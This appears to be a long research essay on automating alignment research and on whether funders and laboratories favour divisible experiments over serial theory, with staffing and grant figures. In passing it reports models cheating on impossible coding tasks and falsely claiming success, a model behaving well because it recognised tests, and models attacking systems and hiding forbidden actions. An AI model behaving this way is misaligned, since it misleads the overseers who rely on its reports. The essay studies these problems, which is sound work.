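If AIs produce ten times as many papers, reviewers will have less time for each, and there will be more room for hidden connections between results. Copies of one model share the same training, so their errors tend to be more correlated. Some later arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

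Agents may also begin to design the metrics themselves. If a person overlooks a flaw in a metric that a thousand agents are trying to improve, it affects all of their work, whereas a flaw in one experiment affects only one result.

Current models already produce bad work and misreport it. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 claimed success in 29%. Testers could catch this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that a model may fake success when it can't complete a task, but they don't measure how often models make errors that nobody finds.

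### Tasks that are unsafe to check by trying

In most fields, people eventually discover hidden errors by using the results. Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment researchers may not be able to find errors this way, because more direct feedback tends to be less safe.

Capabilities researchers can often get fairly direct feedback from tests that aren't very dangerous. They may not be able to tell whether a research idea is good just by reading it, but a good one will eventually improve some benchmark. Even a document about a company's culture may have some effect on profit. Alignment researchers, by contrast, can't release a misaligned superintelligence and then correct the next version.

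A task can be unsafe to check even if its outcome would be clear. For example, nobody would need research taste to recognise whether a superintelligence had seized power when it could. Better judges therefore wouldn't be enough to solve Griffin's problem, because researchers would still need a test that was both safe and close enough to the real situation.

Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fail even though the alignment problem has a solution, if capabilities research keeps its advantage in feedback as AI improves. The risk is lower if each model is only a little more capable than the last, because its failures may then be small enough to survive and similar enough to the next model's to learn from. Leike is hopeful partly because he expects the first human-level automated researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models. He also thinks Anthropic's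 staff will be able to follow what it does, because alignment research is their field.

### Replies to Bowkis and colleagues

One reply is that agents may learn good judgement from tasks people can check. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it becomes good at designing new ones. The skills look related, since both require understanding why models behave as they do.

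Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the two leading approaches, but they point out that such training can be no better than the honesty tests. If the tests measure something other than honesty, the agent learns to predict that instead. Developers also can't directly measure how well the agent's judgement carries over to tasks where they can't mark its work.

A good theory of generalisation would avoid this problem, because developers could work out in advance what would carry over. But if Pachocki is right that developing such a theory probably requires stronger AI, they may have to trust an AI system's research to learn when to trust it. Carlsmith's physics comparison eases this worry only if people can make enough progress on generalisation by experiment, without a full theory.

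Scalable oversight is the other leading approach. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the assessment into smaller questions helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but people would still have to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

As a possible remedy, they suggest having one agent study a large body of research and then produce a few new studies that capture what it learned. To score these, a second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. People would then have a few strong studies to check instead of thousands, which would make shared errors easier to look for. The method wouldn't remove an error that affected the whole original collection, because the second agent would get a high score for reproducing it.

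Carlsmith points out that human research has the same weaknesses. Anyone who believes that people could solve alignment by themselves must also believe that they could recognise a solution, which suggests that they could recognise one written by an AI system. But he says that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do sound research, and they may not have it for an AI system that learned to please its judges.

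A commenter on Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Research by a single model would lose much of that protection. This also weakens Leike's suggestion that models could replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose results that were due to chance, but copies of the same model could make the same mistake every time.

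Even if AI research were as reliable as human research, that might not be enough, because an overall safety assessment has to be correct when people rely on it. Most human science can be wrong for a few decades without serious harm, as physicists were about the ether.

People could also trust AI research less. If they gave a thousand AI studies the weight of ten human ones, hidden errors would slow them down a lot but needn't make them overconfident. This only works if they discount the studies enough, and a company that wants to release its next model has a strong motive not to.

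Commercial motives may help in another way. Companies that want AI to design products or cure cancer also need to judge work that has no simple score, so Carlsmith expects them to spend heavily on the problem. But he worries that they will automate AI research before biology, and that the solutions will arrive too late or only with much more dangerous models.

### The premise that decides the matter

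Both sides expect AI to do a large share of alignment experiments. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. also agree that experiments alone can't show whether a powerful new model is safe. The plan depends on whether an AI system's success at work people can check is good evidence of how well it will do work they can't check.

If it is, the order makes sense, because agents could earn trust on experiments, use experiments to extend that trust to harder judgements, and eventually help with the overall assessment. If it isn't, more agents would mostly add studies that rest on the same untested assumption, and the table above shows how little those studies could be worth.

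The evidence so far is mixed and indirect. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the method from the April study made almost no difference to a production model. People could score the results in both cases, so neither tested the move to work that people can't check.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would come closer. Non-experts could use AI to answer questions that only a specialist can judge, and a specialist could then mark the answers. Agents could also take over the notes and code of a finished research project whose outcome they had never seen, and researchers could compare the agents' decisions with what the original team learned.

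Good results would make the premise much more believable for AI systems that do research at about the human level. Beyond that level, no human specialists could grade the work, so people would have to extrapolate from one generation of models to the next.

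## Do funders and laboratories favour work that divides?

Experiments with a score are easier to automate than theory because their results are easier to check. They may also be easier to fund. A grantmaker can compare two plans to test a model for blackmail more confidently than two attempts to define a goal, and a laboratory can assign 50 engineers to the tests without first needing a new idea. The field's shortage of theorists could reflect a preference among funders and laboratories for work that can be divided, but the shortage alone doesn't establish that.

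### What would count as a bias

A funder is biased towards divisible work if it accepts weaker proposals for it than for serial work, or if its spending doesn't match its own view of what the field needs. Spending 90% of its budget on experiments isn't enough to show bias, because the funder may have received nine good experimental proposals for every good theoretical one. A funder that thinks experiments matter most may be wrong, but it isn't biased in this sense.

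Suppose a funder receives 90 experimental proposals and 10 theoretical ones, and can pay for 20. If it picks 18 experiments and two theory projects, experiments get 90% of the grants, but both kinds of proposal succeed at the same rate, one in five. A single round of grants proves little even if the funder picks 20 experiments and no theory, because a lottery would give that result about one time in ten.

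Success rates can also mislead when one group of proposals is better than the other. Economists studying discrimination in lending avoid this problem by checking whether loans were repaid. If a bank demands more of one group, the borrowers it only just accepts from that group should repay more reliably than those it only just accepts from others. A similar test here would compare how a funder's weakest accepted theory and experimental projects turned out. This isn't possible for alignment yet, because nobody can score the theory work, and on Altair's schedule a substantial body of results takes six years.

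Shares of funding also understate the proportion of researchers who do theory. Ten theorists at $150,000 a year cost $1.5 million. Ten experimenters on the same pay, each using $300,000 of computing a year, cost $4.5 million. A funder that supported both groups would spend 75% of its money on experiments, although only half of the researchers it supported would be experimenters.

### Where the people are

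The most detailed staffing estimates come from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. They are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | over 100 | 34 |
| Safeguards on models in use | over 100 | 6 |
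| Control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 2–20 | 4 |
| Tests for hidden messages in model outputs | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how concepts form) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's programme) | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 |

The table leaves out the largest group, people working on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it or by changing how it runs. The review estimates that more than 500 people do this "in some sense". The eight theory agendas with estimates total between 14 and 73 people, and some people are probably counted more than once.

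Most of those 500 people work in companies' post-training teams. Their work also makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass the company, so a company would employ many of them even if nobody there worried about superintelligence. Their number therefore reflects the market for chatbots more than how anyone ranks research agendas. Without them the gap is smaller but still large, since more people work on capability evaluations alone than on all eight theory agendas combined.

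Some experimental agendas have as few people as the theoretical ones. Tests for hidden messages are very easy to divide among researchers, but by the review's figures, no more people work on them than on natural abstractions. Being easy to divide is evidently not enough to attract staff.

These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. A theorist in the second year of rethinking a definition may not appear at all. One researcher also found that the review's entry on their work listed papers with invented titles.

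### Where the money goes

The reviewers did not compile funding figures, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the field's total budget by research agenda. Funders' announced programmes give mixed evidence on whether they favour work that can be divided.

Some funding programmes exclude theory by design. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI models. A theorist who studied agents in general could not have won one of these grants, however good the proposal. But this was one programme among several, and Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $7.7 million two years earlier.

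The industry-backed AI Safety Fund is a similar case. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content. These subjects leave little room for a theory of agency, but a fund for pressing security problems has no particular duty to pay for one.

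Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, made a broader offer that year. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder's call for technical proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available depending on quality. Most of the areas were experimental, but the list also included conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI, theoretical work on which patterns neural networks tend to learn, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Because the budget could grow, the funder could in principle have paid for theoretical work without rejecting experimental work.

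Coefficient Giving seeks out potential grantees as well as considering the proposals it receives. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement with the funder's technical safety team, says the work includes talking to potential grantees "to pitch them on important neglected work". This suggests that the funder wants more than easy grants.

The UK's Alignment Project is the best evidence against a general bias towards experiments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. In *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an outside reader called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" because it included information theory, game theory and cognitive science.

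The Institute announced the first grants in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in 13 of all those submitted. The fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

In one of the winning projects, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape behaviour, will examine, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour might change if its designers make it forget. Stanford MS&amp;E's *MS&amp;E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another, in which Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

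Other public and private money has gone to theory. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with the mathematics needed to prove that an AI system's actions meet a safety specification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly related to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund has supported evaluations, but it also paid John Wentworth, then an independent researcher, to work on abstraction.

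Newer funding could outweigh all of this. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it called AI resilience. Its announcement didn't break the sum down by type of research, so it doesn't show how much theory will receive.

The British grants show that some funders will pay for theory, but they are weaker evidence that funders will pay for serial work. The Institute had already divided its safety cases into problems that specialists could work on separately, and it then funded 60 projects at once, at an average of about £450,000 each. Van Roy's project may well contain a long chain of reasoning, but the programme as a whole funds theory in its most easily divided form.

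### The decline of agent foundations at MIRI

A grant for theory can depend heavily on one competent reader. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. A year later it promised $3.75 million over three years. In between, it had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding.

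Open Philanthropy gave the review a lot of weight, though it wasn't the only reason for the larger grant. The funder was willing to fund serial theory once someone it trusted could vouch for the work. A group whose work no such person happened to read might have stayed at the lower funding level or received nothing.

MIRI later moved away from this work, but not for lack of money. By early 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had made policy and public communication their priorities. The agent foundations team left that year.

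Elsewhere the work continues on a small scale. Altair runs a fellowship called Dovetail for new researchers. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has about three people, and the 2025 review names four funders for it: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. With that many funders, it is hard to believe that grantmakers refuse this kind of research on principle. The review gives no amounts, however, so they may still have offered too little for the group to grow.

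### Changes of direction inside laboratories

Laboratories employ far more alignment researchers than grants do, and two leading interpretability teams have recently moved towards work that pays off sooner.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team changed its approach. They had tried to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but were disappointed by the progress, both their own and other people's. They now choose a problem that matters for AGI safety, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

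Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as the sparse autoencoders that the field had spent years on.

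The DeepMind team had itself spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and after six months it had learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned much more by testing them on practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that detectors built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

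Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value results within two to five. But they would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. Soares could accept that progress comes in steps, but he doubts that the early steps in a new theory produce anything an experiment could confirm.

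They call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't say that it should stop, but they want to judge it by its results on practical tasks, like all other research. A project that can show a result this year meets that standard much more easily than one that needs ten years before it is useful, even though applying the same standard to both sounds fair.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

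Lindsey gives practical reasons. Anthropic's newest models, like OpenAI's, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to find out why, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Neither team is biased by the definition above, because each has explained what it thinks the field needs and changed its work to match. But a company that keeps releasing models will keep having incidents to investigate, so it may never have time to return to the longer project.

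It is also doubtful that either team gave up serial work for divisible work. A complete catalogue of a model's components would be a huge job that many people could share, if they could agree on the units. The teams gave up a distant payoff. People who complain that laboratories neglect serial research may often be objecting to this preference for quick results, which hurts slow projects whether or not they can be divided.

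Some researchers are moving in the opposite direction. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in this research. Evidently a reported breakthrough can still draw a leading laboratory to an ambitious attempt to understand networks. Cammarata also wants to test explanations with large numbers of AI agents, so the ambitious work may turn out to be easier to divide than less ambitious work.

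### Short grants and measurable goals

Funders who want good theory may still use procedures that hinder it. Coefficient Giving recently ran a call for proposals outside alignment, on tools for high-stakes decisions, and expected a typical project to last six months to two years. With grants of that length, a theorist on Altair's schedule would have to apply for more money at least once before finishing a first paper.

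Suppose a good theorist has a 20% chance of a visible result in any year, and a good experimenter has an 80% chance. After two years, 64% of the theorists and 4% of the experimenters will have no visible result. A funder that renews only those with results will drop nearly two-thirds of its theorists, although all of them were good. If its grants lasted five years, it would drop about a third of them.

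Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied a real difference of this kind in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first renewal. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health are usually shorter, pay for a specified project, and are harder to renew. The economists compared 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes group.

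The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. This is what one would expect if security encouraged people to take risks.

However, the Hughes Institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and it may have seen promise in them that the comparison didn't account for. It also pays generously, so some of the effect may come from the money rather than the length of the appointment.

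Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham found much smaller effects in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They offered American professors hypothetical grants of varying size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks, and most of the changes were small. The professors also valued extra money far more than extra time. People may misjudge how they would react to a real grant, but the results give reason to doubt that longer grants alone would produce a new theory.

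Gaps between funding programmes are also a greater risk for long projects than for short ones. When the Alignment Project announced its grants in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expects to run other academic grants. An experimenter can finish a six-month study and move to something else, but a theorist who expects to need six years doesn't know whether funding will still be available in year three.

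Managers also like goals they can announce in advance and then show they have met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of its hundreds of outside bounty hunters. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met on October 6.

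That is a sensible goal, and outsiders can hold Anthropic to it. Nobody could set a similar one for agent foundations. "Define what a goal is by January" gives no way to tell a good definition from a poor one, and a theorist who spent the year showing that three promising definitions fail might have done the most useful work possible.

Small grants also take more of a grantmaker's time per dollar. Suppose that checking and following up each proposal takes 40 hours. Giving away $40 million then takes 1,600 hours (less than one person-year) in grants of $1 million, but 16,000 hours (about eight person-years) in grants of $100,000. A theorist mostly needs a salary, while an experimental team can use a large computing budget, so a grantmaker with few staff has a reason to prefer the team even if both proposals are equally good. This would be a bias under the definition above, even if nobody involved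 had a low opinion of theory.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers seem to penalise very new ideas even in fields where they are experts. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl report an experiment at a leading American medical school. They had 142 expert reviewers each score 15 research proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores.

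Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality, presumably because they could see more faults. Together, these tendencies are a problem for alignment theory, because the few people who can follow a proposal on agent foundations are likely to have their own rival approach, and everyone else would find it strange.

Low scores for novel proposals could be justified if those proposals were worse. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't track which projects succeeded. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined the results of novel work, using all the research articles from 2001 in a large database. The study counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations after 15 years, but less likely to be highly cited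 in the first few years. A funder that judged them by citations after three years would therefore have underrated them.

Disagreement among reviewers can also hurt a proposal. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues tested this with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw scores they believed came from other experts and could change their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones.

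Suppose one proposal scores 6, 6 and 6 and another scores 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. If reviewers lower their own score by one point when they see a lower one and raise it by half a point when they see a higher one, the second proposal's scores become 8, 5.5 and 3.5, and its average falls to 5.7. The first proposal stays at 6 and gets the grant. Experts disagree about alignment theory more than about almost anything else in the field, so it could lose many close decisions this way even if no reviewer dislikes theory as such.

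All three studies are about established sciences, mostly medicine. At alignment funders, a few well-informed staff often make the decisions instead of a panel of professors, and some funders seek out unusual ideas. The effects may be smaller there or take another form, but no one has run these experiments on alignment grants.

### Looking where there is already light

Benchmarks may draw alignment researchers to faults that are easy to measure, even when other faults matter more. Once a fault has a public score, people can work on it straight away and prove that they have made progress, and similar faults without a score get less attention.

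Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied this problem in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In an online experiment, groups searched among projects whose values they didn't know. In some games, the researchers revealed the value of one project at the start. If that project was good but not the best, many participants settled for it. Individual earnings were then up to 17% lower than in games in which no value was revealed, and the groups were up to 54% less likely to find the best project.

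Accurate information did harm because it stopped people from exploring. The economists found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease, where early data on moderately promising genes delayed more valuable discoveries by 1.6 years on average. They describe this evidence as only suggestive.

This could happen in alignment even if no funder has a preference. A young researcher could study jailbreaks, which have several good benchmarks, or the meaning of manipulation, which has none, and can expect to publish within months by choosing jailbreaks. But the experiment assumed that there was a better project to find. If current theory projects are less promising than benchmark work, researchers who work on benchmarks are making a good choice.

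### Too few grants or too few proposals

A shortage of good conceptual proposals would produce nearly all the same figures as a bias towards work that divides: few theorists, little money for them, and many papers on evaluations.

David Africa, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions. His *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) notes that researchers on three of five agendas under discussion say outright that they haven't found the right questions, and that theory posts are hard to fill. Funders can't easily fix this by offering more money to people who don't yet know what to propose.

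Africa nevertheless recommends that funders stop paying people to carry out well-specified technical work, because AI agents are taking it over, and instead support researchers who can set directions and make problems precise. A funder that agreed but still paid mainly for people to run experiments would be biased, because its spending would not match its own view. Grant figures broken down by type of work would show whether this is happening, but funders rarely publish them.

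Even a complete list of applications wouldn't fully separate the two explanations, because a funder's bias can cause a shortage of proposals. Graduate students who think that theory never gets funded will learn to build evaluations instead. Ten years later, the funder may treat every theory proposal fairly but receive hardly any, and the list wouldn't show that its earlier bias caused the shortage.

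The clearest test is to fund only theory and see who applies. The Alignment Project came fairly close to this in mathematics, economics and theoretical computer science, and received more than 800 applications in a single round. The Institute hasn't published how many were theoretical or how good the rejected ones were. Still, the result suggests that many capable people outside the field will work on alignment theory if someone gives them a well-defined problem and pays them.

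No funder has tried the same thing for agent foundations on a similar scale, with posts of five years or more and no requirement to start from a precise problem. If such an offer attracted only a handful of good candidates, that would be strong evidence of a shortage, but if it attracted 50, funders would have to explain why they hadn't found them before.

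## Is a preference for divisible work justified?

If funders and laboratories favour divisible work, they may be right to. A field with a lot of money and a short deadline might improve safety most by running thousands of tests and training experiments. It might also spend the money without getting closer to the one result it needed. Which is more likely depends partly on whether alignment requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, and partly on how much time is left, which nobody knows.

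### Money goes further where many people can use it

A simple argument for the preference starts from the size of the budget:

1. A funder should spend each dollar where it does the most good.
2. Serial work can use only a few people, while divisible work can use hundreds.
3. A funder with a large budget should therefore spend most of it on divisible work.

In Soares's model of 1,000 person-years, the four long pieces need four people. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $600,000 a year. A funder giving away $40 million a year would have to spend more than 98% of it on something else, even if it thought the long pieces were the most important work.

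The reply is that this argument applies to a funder's last dollar, not the first, so it gives no reason to leave the four posts empty. If promising long projects exist, spending 98% of the budget on divisible work may be sensible, but spending 100% is a mistake.

If time is short, there is also a limit to how much money divisible work can absorb. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development by itself: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, Forethought doubts that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new projects and researchers take time to get going. Within a range of two to ten years, Forethought tentatively advises people who can already do useful work against AI takeover to concentrate on the nearer end, and funders to concentrate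 on the further end. A funder who followed that advice would plan mainly for cases in which some long projects have time to finish.

### Results that people can check

The second argument is about learning from mistakes:

1. A funder can correct its mistakes only if it finds out which projects worked.
2. It finds out sooner when projects have results that people can check.
3. Money spent on such projects therefore does more good over time.

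Suppose each project takes one person eight years, half of all projects are worthless, and a funder can pay for 80 person-years. If nobody can tell good projects from bad ones until the end, the funder pays for ten and gets five good ones. If a test after one year picks out the bad ones, the funder can start almost 18 projects, stop half of them, and finish nearly nine good ones for the same money.

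Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course partly for this reason, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

But the test is useful only if it leads funders to the right projects. frmsaul quotes the maxim "If you can't measure it, you can't improve it", but concedes that some safety problems are hard to turn into a score. One example is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is what people most need to know about any technique they plan to rely on. A funder that supported only projects with a score would get better at solving problems that are easy to score and tend to neglect ones like this.

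The argument also supports some serial work, such as a long proof that takes one mathematician years to find but that others can check.

### How much time is left

The most severe argument against serial work is that it will arrive too late:

1. Alignment research helps only if somebody finishes it before the AI it was meant to make safe exists.
2. The conceptual chain will take longer than that.
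3. Work on the chain is therefore worth nothing.

Some of the people closest to the technology expect AGI very soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026), up from an earlier 50%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects human-level ability across a broad range of thinking within two to three years.

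The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which a panel of outside experts gave much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

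Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. (This is only approximate, because median answers to different questions don't have to fit together.)

The different milestones explain part of the gap between these forecasts, since an AI could do what most people do and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. But they can't explain all of it, because if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, long before the panel's median.

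Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took what those leaders expected within six months, and allowed six to 18 months for it, would have done pretty well. Applying the same adjustment to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would give a range of two to nine years, though nobody has tested the rule over so long a period.

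The panel made a similar mistake while its survey was still open. The experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by the research group METR. Their median was 3.4 hours, and the record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

But a poor forecast about software tasks doesn't show that the panel is wrong about every office job. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that AI advances fastest where computers can check its work, as they often can with code. He counts the gap between these clean tasks and messy ones among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

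So nobody can say whether the chain is longer than the time left. An eight-year chain that started today would end in late 2034, which is too late if Legg's dates are right but probably leaves plenty of time if the panel's are.

### Handing over unfinished theory

Sequential research may be worth starting even if people can't finish it. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems capable of research could later continue it, provided people had developed the ideas far enough to tell them what to pursue. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about which directions matter. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, because interpretability and similar work may be useful sooner anyway.

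In the discussion below the essay, one critic accepts that a partial theory is better than none but guesses that a short deadline still makes theoretical work about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from work on the models that companies are about to release. A flawed theory could also do harm by steering AI researchers in the wrong direction.

Another commenter points out that somebody has to choose to use computing power on the unfinished theory. If the leaders of AI companies have never heard of an agenda or don't respect it, their agents probably won't pursue it, so theorists should work harder to explain why their work matters. A third replies that outsiders can pursue the agenda themselves as long as companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best. That may be enough for research that is mostly thinking, but it is less likely to be enough for research that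 needs a lot of computing.

### Why long chains might have to start first

Soares's argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time:

1. The longest chain sets the earliest date at which the project can finish.
2. Extra divisible work does not shorten that chain.
3. Extra divisible work therefore gains no time.

This holds only if the rest of the project is ready by the time the chain ends. In Soares's model, 36 people can finish the short pieces in the 25 years that the long ones take. If the field had only 20 people for the short pieces, that work would take 45 years, and hiring more experimenters would finish the project sooner.

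Divisible work might also delay the deadline. If evaluations persuaded a company or a government to hold back a dangerous model for two years, people doing sequential research would have two more years to work. This would be the reverse of the trade Soares warned against. Many employees of AI companies want to be able to slow development. Wiblin lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 of them, that calls for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development.

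A related argument is about the order of work:

1. Nobody can squeeze a long chain into the last few years before a deadline.
2. A funder can squeeze divisible work into those years by hiring more people.
3. The field should therefore start its long chains first.

The philosopher Toby Ord considered this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when the deadline looked much further away. He compares deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before starting the next, so some people may have to start early. But Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others he discusses. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

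Ord calls the source of that risk nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Early work that recruited more people or found a better direction could be worth ten times as much as it would be later.

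The difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is especially harmful to work that requires many steps in sequence, because researchers have to choose a direction first. MIRI's early work on stable self-improvement is an example, since few alignment researchers now think everything else depends on it.

However, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, so people who waited for a clearer view would still have time to act on it. They might have very little time today. He also made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction or shows whether a risk is credible. A quick round of experiments can do that, so his reasoning also supports doing some divisible work early.

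### Leaving the divisible work to AI

A newer argument for putting people on serial work comes from the falling price of everything else:

1. AI agents can already do a good deal of divisible research cheaply, at least where it has a score.
2. They will take longer to become good at conceptual work.
3. People should therefore do the conceptual work now and leave the rest to agents.

Wen and colleagues gave a similar reason for building their agents. Researchers have limited time, and the time they spend on clearly stated problems can't go to the "vaguer, riskier bets" that depend most on people's judgement. Their agents cost $22 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so at those rates a funder can buy nearly seven hours of an agent's time for the price of one hour of a person's. Forethought adds that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many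 equally skilled copies as it can afford, without having to find and hire them.

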